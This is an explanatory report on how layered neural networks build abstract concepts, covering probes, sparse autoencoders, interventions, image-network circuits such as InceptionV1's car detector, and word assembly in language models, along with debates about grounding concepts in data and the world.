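# How layered neural networks form abstract concepts, and whether those concepts stay tied to data

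## Layers, features, concepts, and what it means to ground them

A deep neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of small calculations. In an image classifier, the first list holds the colour values of pixels and the last holds a score for each category. In a language model, the first list represents pieces of words and the last gives a probability for every piece that could come next. Training, not a programmer, determines the intermediate steps by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs fit the examples. A trained network often computes intermediate quantities that correspond to things people have words for, such as an edge, a wheel, a bird or an angry tone. Researchers want to know how those quantities form, and whether one that corresponds to "bird" depends on evidence of a bird or only on something that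 happened to accompany birds in the training examples.

### Layers, vectors, neurons and directions

Two inputs will serve as examples: a photograph of an owl on a fence post beside a river, and the sentence "The owl crossed the river and settled on the bank." An image network that takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, receives the photograph as 150,528 numbers. A layer is one stage of processing. In its plainest form it computes

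h = φ(Wx + b),

where x is the list that comes in, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets, and φ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number separately. A common choice for φ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. The result h is a vector, which here means no more than an ordered list of numbers, and it is the layer's representation of the photograph. The next layer takes h as its own x.

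Each position in the vector is a neuron, and the number in that position is the neuron's activation. A direction mixes neurons by giving each one a weight. Suppose a layer has only two neurons and the owl photograph produces h = (2, 1). The first neuron's activation is 2. The dot product of h with the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, which measures how far h extends along v. A neuron is the special case of a direction with all its weight on one position, such as (1, 0).

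Researchers look for directions because single neurons are often hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, reports that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people would consider unrelated. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a layer with d neurons represents many more than d features by giving each its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Each neuron then takes part in many features. The survey presents this as a hypothesis and mentions work in which neurons responded to several features even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own. It also leaves open whether every concept has a direction, since some seem to lie on curved surfaces or spread over several subspaces.

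The sentence enters a language model as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token has its own vector at every layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it:

h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention brings in information from other positions in the sentence. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) resembles the formula for h above and works on each position separately. The word "bank" starts with the same word vector here as in a sentence about loans. Once attention has brought in information from "river", the two vectors for "bank" can differ, and a direction that represents riversides can become active there even though the word is ambiguous by itself.

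A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction responds to. A concept is a category or property that people can name. For Barez and colleagues, a concept needs no human name, and a feature must affect the network's behaviour as well as correlate with a concept. Nameable concepts are more useful here because we can say what would count as evidence only if we can name the concept. Much earlier work never tested whether features affect behaviour, so "feature" in the looser sense does not imply that the network uses the property.

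### Depth and abstraction

In *Representation Learning*, a review written as deep networks were beginning to win image-recognition contests, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) gave two reasons why stacking layers should produce something like a concept.

One argument for deep networks was that they can re-use their parts. A detector for slanted edges can serve the owl's wing, the fence post and the line of the river bank, and the features that later layers build from edges can also serve many objects. The number of paths through a network, and so the number of ways to re-use its parts, can grow exponentially with depth. Three fully connected layers of ten neurons contain 1,000 paths through 30 neurons, while six such layers contain a million paths through 60. Bengio and colleagues cite theorems on families of functions that a deep circuit can represent with exponentially fewer parts than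 a shallow one, but these theorems do not establish that the functions needed for photographs or sentences belong to those families. The review also describes a hierarchy of the world's concepts, in which the more abstract ones are defined in terms of the less abstract. It presents this hierarchy as a prior, meaning an assumption about the world that might be useful to build into a learning system.

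The other reason was abstraction itself. On this account, an abstract concept stays the same under most local changes to the input. If the owl turns its head, the light fades, or the camera moves a metre to the left, nearly all of the 150,528 numbers change, but "owl" should not. A function with that property is highly non-linear in the pixels, so the network needs φ. Without φ, two layers would compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x, the output of a single layer. The same holds for any number of purely linear layers, so stacking them makes the result no more abstract.

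The review describes higher-layer features as potentially more abstract and "more removed from the data", which can mean two things. A feature for owls may ignore lighting, pose and background, as a concept should, or it may no longer depend on whether an owl is there. Depth does not guarantee the first without the second. Bengio and colleagues were wary of invariance as a goal, because an invariant feature discards information and it is often hard to know beforehand which information will matter. They preferred representations that separate the causes of variation and keep as many of them as possible. Whether trained networks discard the right information is an empirical question, to be judged on the rest of the evidence.

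### Three meanings of "abstract"

The word "abstract" is used in at least two senses. In Bengio's sense, a concept is abstract if it covers many varied cases, so "animal" is more abstract than "owl". In everyday speech, an abstract concept is more often one with nothing to point at, such as justice. *On abstraction* (Bolognesi, Burgers and Caselli, 2020) analysed more than 13,000 nouns on separate scales for concreteness, which separates "banana" from "justice", and specificity, which separates "rocking chair" from "furniture". A concept can be general but concrete, like furniture, or fairly specific but not concrete, like restorative justice, an example from *Beyond concreteness*. In the experiments of *Specificity effect in concrete/abstract semantic categorization task*, people processed specific concepts faster than general ones, whether or not the concepts were concrete.

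Part of the confusion arises because different fields use the word "abstraction" differently. According to *Specificity ratings for Italian data*, cognitive scientists usually use it to mean detachment from perception, while computer scientists use it to mean detachment from particular instances.

Work on neural networks adds another sense, in which a concept is abstract if the network encodes it the same way across contexts. Barez and colleagues come closest to a definition when they require that a concept be identifiable as the same unit of information wherever it appears, so that "financial institution" is the same unit whether the text is about mortgages or a robbery. A direction for owls that works equally well for photographs, line drawings and captions is abstract in this sense, even though "owl" is not a very general concept and owls are visible. Finding one of these properties in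 an experiment does not establish the others, so it matters which one the researchers measured.

### Three ties

A concept inside a network can be tied to something outside it in at least three distinct ways. A feature is tied to the input if it is active when, and because, the particular image or text contains evidence for the concept. It is tied to the training data if the form the concept takes inside the network, such as its direction and which other directions lie close to it, can be derived from statistics of the examples. It is tied to the world if the concept refers to real things, such as owls themselves and not only pictures or mentions of them. This three-way division is this report's own. The literature has no agreed scheme, and researchers use "grounding" for many different relations.

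A feature can reflect the statistics of the training set without being properly tied to the input. Suppose nearly every owl in a training set sits against a night sky. A network can then reduce its errors with a feature that responds to dark backgrounds, but its owl score will rise for an empty night sky and stay low for the owl by the river at noon. Because darkness was statistical evidence for owls in that training set, "evidence" here has to mean signs of the owl itself, such as its shape, plumage or face, and not whatever happened to accompany owls in the examples.

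In the opposite case, the tie to the world is missing. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives an example, a slightly stronger version of a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the line and answers both castaways in the other's place. When "coconut" arrives, the octopus's state is tied to the incoming signal, which it depends on, and to the earlier messages, whose statistics shaped it. But the octopus has never encountered coconuts themselves, and the intuition is that its signals mean something only to the castaways.

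The puzzle behind the octopus example is older. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could have meanings of their own instead of meanings "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He was criticising artificial intelligence that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, based only on their shapes. His example was learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. This is hard for someone who already speaks another language, though cryptologists do something similar by drawing on a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone with no first language, because every definition leads only to more undefined marks. A footnote adds that access to all Chinese-language literature would not help, a point that now seems relevant to language models. His solution was to tie some elementary names to the senses. If a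 system can pick out horses and stripes by sight, then "zebra", defined as "horse" and "stripes", is also tied to the senses, and the system could recognise its first zebra from the description alone. He suggested using a neural network to find the visual features that reliably separate horses from everything else.

Harnad's proposed solution therefore resembles what image networks now do. It is less clear whether it connects words to the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who distinguish five notions of grounding, object that linking a word to a sensory representation only links one internal state to another, and doesn't explain how the sensory state connects to anything outside. They regard referential grounding as the decisive notion, and it is the same as the tie to the world defined above. Another of their notions is relational grounding, in which words get meaning from their relations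 to other words. It includes the patterns of co-occurrence where the tie to the training data begins. They think some language models do refer to things in the world, a disputed claim that is best considered alongside the evidence on how words become tied to what is in the context. The standard methods for studying networks mostly address the two ties other than the tie to the world.

### Tools for looking inside

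The simplest way to interpret a feature is to look at the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs a large collection of images or texts through the network, ranks them by the feature's activation, and inspects the top few dozen. If all of them show birds, "bird" is a fair first label. But if they all show owls at night, the researcher can't tell whether the feature responds to owls or to darkness. Looking only at the top inputs also misses weaker responses, which the same feature may have to kites and aeroplanes. At best, the method shows what tends to be present when the feature is strongly active, not which part of the input activated it.

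A linear probe starts from the other end, with a concept the researcher already has in mind. It is a simple classifier,

ŷ = g(Wh + b),

trained on a layer's vectors h to predict a label y, such as whether the photograph contains a bird; g turns the raw score into a prediction. The network itself stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, introduced the method and found that classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier in deeper layers. That fits the expectation about depth, though the paper puts it down to training, which demands linear separability of the last layer and so indirectly shapes the earlier ones. Probes work on less visible properties as well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that reads whether a statement is true from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, an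 open language model from Meta, with 94% accuracy on unambiguous test statements.

It is tempting to conclude that the model has worked out the truth by layer 12 and later layers sometimes override it, and *Understanding Large Language Models* does draw roughly that conclusion. The probe alone does not license it. A probe shows that information is present in a form a linear classifier can read, not that the network uses it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, make the point with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three whole numbers i, j and k, and has three neurons:

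- neuron A computes i + j
- neuron B computes i + j + k
- neuron C computes k

The output copies neuron B and gives the other two neurons a weight of zero. For the input (1, 2, 3), the neurons hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Neuron A has no effect on the output, yet a probe on it reads the sum i + j perfectly for every input. Anyone who had guessed that the network first adds two numbers and then the third would wrongly take this as confirmation. Large networks can hold unused information too. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, warns that a network can incidentally encode linguistic properties it doesn't need for its task.

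Probes can also succeed by learning the task themselves. The usual check is a control task, devised by Hewitt and Liang. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes how the experimenter gives each word a random label, keeps that label fixed for every occurrence of the word, and trains a second probe to predict these labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. When Geiger and colleagues probed BERT, a language model from Google, for the logical relation between matching words in two sentences, accuracy was close to 100% at almost every position and layer, but selectivity was high only in the last few layers. They suggest that earlier layers carry more information about the identity of each word, so a probe there may memorise the pairs. A probe's failure is also inconclusive,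 because a property may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot read.

Both of these methods need either a feature to inspect or a concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies candidate features without labels. It is a small separate network that takes a layer's vector x, encodes it as a longer list f in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds the vector from that list:

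f = φ(W_e x + b_e), x̂ = W_d f + b_d.

Each column of W_d is a direction, and the columns together form a dictionary. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a dictionary eight times as wide has 32,768 entries, of which perhaps a few dozen are active for the word "bank" in the example sentence. In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the sum of the activations in f. The constant λ sets how much accuracy is traded for sparsity. The penalty uses this sum instead of the number of active entries because that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which makes it unusable for gradient-based training. Designers also typically fix the length of each column of W_d, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking f and stretching the columns to match, without making f any sparser.

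If an SAE is good, a few directions from its fixed dictionary are enough to approximate the layer's vector, but the network may not compute with those directions. People usually label the directions by looking at the inputs that activate them most, so the labels have all the weaknesses of that method. Dictionaries can also go wrong, especially when they have to represent both general and specific concepts. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of one block of the network from the block's input, so it approximates the block's computation instead of describing a layer's state.

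Only an intervention tests whether the network uses something. The experimenter removes, adds noise to or replaces an internal value while the network is running, and observes the effect on the output. Geiger and colleagues favour replacing it with a value from another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that a certain location holds the sum of the first two. The experimenter runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and saves the value at that location, then runs it on (1, 2, 3), which should give 6, and inserts the saved value at the same location partway through. If the hypothesis is right, the output becomes 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In the three-neuron network above, replacing neuron A's 3 with a 9 leaves the output at 6, so the hypothesis fails this test even though it passed the probe.

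Removal works on directions too. To take out whatever the vector h holds along a probe's direction w, subtract that component:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

With h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), this leaves (0.8, −0.6), which scores zero along w. If the network now fails at its task, this suggests that it needed the information, though the subtraction may have damaged another concept that shared the direction. If the network performs as well as before, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* would conclude that the task does not need the property. Barez and colleagues caution that the network may still have been using the property and may have fallen back on a second copy elsewhere. Both claims can be true, because a network can use a property without needing it, but experimenters do not always say which one they mean. Researchers chain many such tests together to try to map circuits, which are sets of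 features and the connections through which earlier features drive later ones. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance.

Changing an internal value tests the link from the feature to the output. To test the link from the input to the feature, the experimenter has to change the photograph by painting out the owl, leaving the river and the fence post, and checking whether the feature stops activating.

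## How image networks build objects from edges, textures and parts

*Zoom In* (2020), an essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, gives one of the clearest examples of a network building an object from parts. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Partway through the network, a single neuron responds to cars. Its inputs include detectors for wheels and windows, and the weights on those inputs determine where each part has to appear.

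### A car detector made of wheels and windows

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means that each layer applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. A neuron therefore produces a map of activations, one per position, and a wheel detector can respond to a wheel anywhere in the picture. A neuron in a later layer reads the maps of earlier neurons through its own grid. Its activation at position p is

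a(p) = φ(b + Σₖ Σ_δ wₖ(δ) hₖ(p + δ)),

where hₖ is the map of earlier neuron k, δ runs over the positions in the grid, b is an offset, and φ is the ReLU. Every earlier neuron has a separate weight at every grid position. The weights therefore settle both which parts count as evidence and where those parts must appear. In the car detector, wheels count at the bottom of the grid and windows at the top.

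In a toy example with invented numbers, a car detector covers a 3 by 3 grid of positions. Window detectors have a weight of 1 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, wheel detectors have the reverse, and b is −2. If each part is detected with an activation of 1, an upright car with one window above two wheels produces 1 + 2 − 2 = 1. The same car upside down produces −1 − 2 − 2 = −5, which the ReLU replaces with zero. Two wheels with no window above them produce 2 − 2 = 0, so a bicycle doesn't activate the detector either.

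Earlier layers combine simpler features in the same way. According to *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, the first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to edges at a particular angle. Detectors for lines and short curves come next, and one early circle detector combines several of those curves. Olah and colleagues looked most closely at a family of neurons that respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron takes input from simpler curve detectors through a 5 by 5 grid of weights, and the positive weights trace the shape of the arc. At each point along the arc, a short curve in the matching orientation raises the neuron's activation, and one in the opposing orientation lowers it.

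Researchers tested the curve detectors in seven ways. Among other things, they generated images that maximised each neuron's activation, drew artificial curves at many angles, rotated photographs until one detector stopped responding and a neighbouring one started, and built a working imitation by setting the weights by hand. These tests are good evidence that curves activate the neurons, though some rare other input might also do so. The account of the car detector is much shorter and relies on reading the weights. These show how the wheel detector would affect the car detector if it were active, and the strongest weights are easy to interpret, but a neuron also has many small weights whose combined effect is harder to judge.

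The car detector is a single neuron, but in the next layer the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that respond mainly to dogs. Olah and colleagues attribute this to superposition, which saves neurons and works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In these later layers, no single neuron is active only for cars, so a researcher testing whether the car concept is still tied to the data has to examine a direction across many neurons.

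### Tolerance to position and pose

In a convolutional layer, when a car shifts within the image, the activations it produces shift with it. To depend less on exact position, many networks add max pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. If a wheel detector reaches 0.9 somewhere in a block of 3 by 3 positions, the next layer receives 0.9 wherever in the block the wheel was, so it can't recover the wheel's exact position. A little pooling lets the same detector in a later layer accept the wheels of a van and a sports car, despite small differences in their positions. Pooling over the whole image at once would leave only a list of parts, and the network couldn't tell a car from a pile of car parts.

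Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, measured how a network's tolerance to changes in an image grows with depth. They shifted, resized and rotated five photographs and compared the feature vectors before and after. Small changes greatly affected the first layer but had a much smaller effect near the top of the network. The final output was stable when they shifted or resized the picture, but generally not when they rotated it.

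Pose is harder, because a dog facing left and a dog facing right have their parts in different places. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron then takes input from both. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". A simpler method would be to ignore the arrangement and respond to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, but the arrangement matters within each InceptionV1 pathway. For example, a neuron for a head with a neck responds only when the head is on the correct side. The separation between the pathways is incomplete, because some connections bypass them and carry information about fur or snouts directly to the later head detectors.

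The resulting dog-head neuron is abstract in that it covers varied cases, but it stays tied to the input. It responds to dog heads facing either direction because the network has learned each direction separately, with its own evidence. This invariance is more specific than the general insensitivity to detail that Bengio and colleagues worried about.

### Earlier evidence on what each layer responds to

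Researchers tried to find out what the middle layers of these networks respond to long before anyone traced a car detector through the weights. The first layer was easy to interpret because its weights apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as small pictures. For later layers, Zeiler and Fergus ran the network backwards. They kept one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and passed the result down through the layers using the same filters, flipped. Pooling can't be undone exactly because it discards positions, so they recorded where each maximum was on the way up and put the values back there on the way down. This produces an image of the structure in the input that contributed to that activation.

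They applied this method to the nine strongest activations of each randomly selected feature in an eight-layer network they had trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. The second layer responded to corners and combinations of edge and colour. The third responded to textures such as mesh and to patches of text, the fourth to more specific things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects, including keyboards and dogs in varied poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer feature seemed to have little in common, but the reconstruction showed that the feature was responding to the grass behind the objects.

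Zeiler and Fergus also slid a grey square across test pictures to see which regions the network depended on. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but the classification depended most on the wheel. The strongest feature in a layer therefore does not necessarily decide the answer.

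A few well-chosen pictures can't show how common such features are. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced inspection with a score. They assembled pictures in which people or software had marked the regions belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, from colours to scenes. For each neuron k, they then marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5% of all its activations, and compared these regions Mₖ with the labelled regions L_c for each concept c:

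IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L_c|.

The score, intersection over union, is the area where the neuron's marked regions and the concept's labeled regions overlap, divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over all the pictures. A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it looks because a neuron's marked regions cover only about 0.5% of the total area. Even if they all fell inside a concept that filled 5% of the area, the score would be only about 0.1.

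*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues' extended version of the study, gives the most detailed counts by layer. These counts are based on human descriptions, not on the overlap score. Raters described the image patches that most activated each neuron in AlexNet, an early convolutional network that was trained in this case to recognise places such as kitchens and coasts. Other raters then checked the descriptions.

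| Layer | Neurons | Interpretable | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

In the first layer, 55 of the 57 interpretable neurons detect colours or textures and 2 detect objects. In the fifth layer, 35 of 194 detect colours or textures and 114 detect objects. The proportions shift, but every layer detects more than one kind of feature. Part detectors are scarce throughout this network. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) found more of them in a network trained to classify objects, where their share was largest around the fourth layer.

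The labels are less certain than the counts suggest. Raters accepted 37% of the labels that the overlap score had assigned to interpretable neurons in the first layer, and 71% in the fifth. The automatic label for one neuron in the fourth layer was "crosswalk", while the human description was "horizontal lines". If most striped regions in the test pictures are crosswalks, a high overlap with crosswalks doesn't show whether the neuron detects the object or its texture.

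Zhou and colleagues also found signs that the training task shapes the concepts a network forms. Networks that learned without labels, for example by tracking patches through video, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to add colour to greyscale photographs had almost no colour detectors. In the scene network, two neurons that ended up as detectors for cars and aeroplanes had detected roads earlier in training. Roads are a fair clue to both in photographs, so the neurons seem to have begun with the surroundings and moved to the object. The finished car detector may still respond somewhat to an empty road, but its best-matching label wouldn't show this.

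The evidence so far doesn't show that a network uses its object detectors. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested this by switching off neurons in VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network trained on 365 kinds of scene. For "ski resort", the four most important neurons in the last convolutional layer detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without those four, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the top 20, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy over all scenes hardly changed. When they kept only those 20 and switched off the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%. Across all 365 scenes, removing each scene's 20 most important neurons reduced accuracy on that scene to an average of 53.0%.

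The same study also tested whether a detector works outside its training data. The network was never given a label for aeroplanes, and its training images of airfields and runways didn't always contain one, but one neuron came to respond to aeroplanes. On ImageNet, which has different images and categories from the training set, a simple threshold on that neuron's activation distinguished aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Aeroplanes often appear with sky and tarmac in ImageNet too, so the background may have contributed to this result.

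### Broad categories separate before narrow ones

Researchers can also study how categories form by looking at which images a layer places close together, instead of at individual neurons. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) passed 90,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 from each of 300 categories, through ResNet152, a 152-layer convolutional network. At selected layers, they estimated how densely the images' vectors were packed around each point and located the density peaks, which are dense groups separated by sparser regions. They used the category labels only after finding the peaks, to see which images each one contained.

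At the input, the images formed two large peaks, roughly corresponding to light and dark pictures. By layer 34 the network had erased that division, leaving a single peak. At layer 97 two new peaks appeared, one mostly of animals and the other mostly of artefacts, and at layer 142 these two still held 97% of the images. Over the next few layers they broke up, first into groups such as dogs, insects and four-wheeled vehicles, then into single categories. At layer 142, about 10% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to its own category, compared with 72% at the end of this transition. The "nucleation" in the title refers to the abruptness of the change, which resembles crystals forming in a liquid.

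The network separates animals from artefacts only roughly. Doimo and colleagues measured agreement between peaks and categories with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match. The index reached only 0.22 for animals and artefacts, compared with 0.55 for the 300 categories at the end of the network. Even so, the broad groups were still visible in the final layer. Peaks for related animals were joined by denser regions than peaks for unrelated ones, and a tree drawn from these connections resembled a biological family tree. The training labels treat all categories as equally different, so this arrangement must have come from the pictures themselves. Doimo and colleagues point out that closely related animals tend to look alike.

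Linear probes show a much more gradual change in the same network. In a doctoral thesis that extends the work, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2022), Doimo found that probe accuracy rose almost steadily from layer to layer, both for the 300 categories and for telling animals from objects. The two results are compatible because a probe is trained with labels and can find a boundary through an evenly spread cloud of points, while a peak appears only once the network has opened a gap between groups. A probe can therefore identify the categories well before they form separate clusters.

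The sudden transition was typical of convolutional networks but not of all image networks. Doimo also examined a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Its categories emerged more gradually, starting in the middle of the network. After the seventh of its 24 blocks, two clusters had split off, one of 7,000 images (80% animals) and one of 11,000 (90% animals), while some 40,000 images remained in one mixed cluster. In iGPT, a transformer that learned to generate images without labels, the peaks never matched the categories, although in its middle layers about a third of an image's nearest neighbours shared its category. Similar images therefore moved closer together without labels, but forming a distinct cluster for each category seems to require them.

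### Tracing features through vision transformers

Individual neurons in vision transformers tend to be harder to interpret than those in convolutional networks, so recent work looks at sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained an SAE on each layer of three models: a standard vision transformer (ViT) trained on labelled photographs; CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions; and DINOv2, which learned from pictures alone. People then annotated 200 features per layer, 6,600 in all. Features for colours and lines dominated the early layers, and features for object parts and objects became more common in later ones. One feature in the middle of the ViT responded to the foreheads of many different animals. The middle layers also contained features that people found hard to name, such as one for the narrow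 space between two objects.

Many of the ViT's early features resembled those of InceptionV1, but patch boundaries could interfere with them. One first-layer feature responded to an L-shaped corner when it fell neatly inside a patch, but not when it straddled two. Convolution mostly avoids this problem because it slides its grid across the whole picture. A few layers later, the ViT had curve detectors that together covered all angles. It built them as InceptionV1 did, forming lines from colour contrasts and curves from lines.

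More recent evidence also supports this progression, but it is weaker. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) trained SAEs on six of the 24 layers of a large CLIP model. It reports colours and simple textures in early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes near the end, and illustrates these with example features. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*, by Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), reports that abstraction increases with depth in a small three-layer network attached to CLIP, in which each layer learns from its own local objective. The first layer had a neuron for eggnog, the second had one for chains, padlocks and other things that fasten, and the third had one for water in the background. The claim rests on inspecting examples like these. The paper's numerical scores, which average about 0.83, measure how consistently each of 430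 preselected neurons fits a one-sentence description, not whether later layers are more abstract. The network also starts from CLIP's finished image vectors, so it can't show how edges become objects.

The residual replacement model goes beyond cataloguing features and asks which ones drive which. It treats the SAE features at each layer as nodes and estimates the importance of a connection from an earlier feature u to a later feature d as

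I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) × (∂d/∂u) × (u − u′),

where m is the score for the category and u′ is the typical (median) activation of u. If u is 3 above its median, each unit of u adds 2 to d, and each unit of d adds 0.5 to m, the importance is 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3. The procedure starts in the last layer with the few features that matter most for the category. It then moves back one layer at a time, each time keeping the features with the strongest connections to those it has already selected.

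For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, keeping three features per layer gives a circuit that is easy to follow. Up to layer 5, the selected features respond mainly to green. Detectors for round shapes join them at layer 6 and become detectors for round fruit by layer 8. At layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears and persists through the final layer.

A tidy story of this kind needs a check on whether the selected features account for the network's answer. The paper's measure, faithfulness, is

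(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty)),

where m(empty) is the category score with no features kept and m(full) the score with all of them. If the full model scores 10, the empty one 2 and the circuit 9, faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5%. Averaged over circuits of different sizes for 1,500 ImageNet pictures, the results were:

| Model | Traced features | Traced neurons | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
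| ViT | 94.1% | 61.4% | 30.2% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 32.4% | 27.0% |

The random circuits are the important control, because keeping enough features of any kind recovers part of the score. Traced features beat random circuits by a wide margin in every model, while traced neurons in CLIP barely beat them. Removing features separates traced circuits from random ones less clearly. Taking out the traced circuit lowered the ViT's score on this scale by 99.6%, but taking out random features lowered it by 78.1%. To test the connections themselves, the researchers removed the selected features in one layer and measured how much the activations of those selected in later layers fell. The average drop was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits.

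These circuits tell us less than the InceptionV1 car detector about where an object's parts must be. To keep the circuits small, the method averages each feature over all the patches, so a circuit can include "wheel" but cannot specify that the wheel must be at the bottom. The ViT does have features for position, including one for the left side of an object, but the averaged circuit for a category doesn't show how they combine with the object's parts. The method also leaves out what attention and the MLP blocks do between the features in a circuit.

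A faithful circuit can also rely on the wrong evidence. For a photograph of a freight car, the main inputs to the ViT's freight-car feature were features for wheels, containers and graffiti. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, so all three features helped the model identify them during training. The connections don't show that graffiti is less a part of a freight car than a wheel is, so a person has to recognise the difference. Other such shortcuts include surface texture and words written in the picture. The researchers identified a misleading feature of this kind in each of seven categories, switched it off, and tested whether the model could tell pictures of the real object from pictures that contained only the misleading cue. The score, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet as a whole fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

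## How language models move from word pieces to concepts

A language model receives text as tokens, which are often only parts of words. "Unhappiness" can be split into "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which has the meaning of the whole word. On the usual account, early layers combine tokens into words and phrases, middle layers represent meaning in a way that depends less on the wording or even the language, and late layers convert that meaning into a specific next token. A concept is abstract in this sense if the model represents it the same way across contexts. For example, "small" would be abstract if English, French and Chinese sentences activated the same features for it.

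*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (2026) traces the idea that layers process language in stages to 2019 work by Jawahar, Tenney and their colleagues, who associated lower layers with the surface form of words, middle layers with syntax and upper layers with meaning. Later studies tend to place meaning in the middle layers, because the last layers of a model that predicts text have to prepare the prediction. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) describes a phase of composition and abstraction followed by a phase of prediction, and reports that middle layers best predict recorded human brain activity.

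### Assembling words

Researchers call the first step detokenization. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), the term comes from a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the model had received as "Libert" and "arian".

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether the last piece of a word comes to represent the whole word. They took the last piece's vector from one layer of Llama 2 7B, an open 32-layer model from Meta, and put it in place of the word in a prompt asking the model to repeat that word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases. For 22.6% of words split into several pieces, no layer's vector worked. Either the model never forms a single representation of those words or this test can't find it.

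The researchers also made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of real words, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. At layer 13, a classifier that compared the last piece's vector with its nearest neighbours told words from nonwords with 89% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 61% with the second-to-last piece, so the signal seems to depend on a completed word rather than just a familiar run of pieces. Misspelled words were harder, but the last piece's vector still matched the correct spelling in about 40% of cases.

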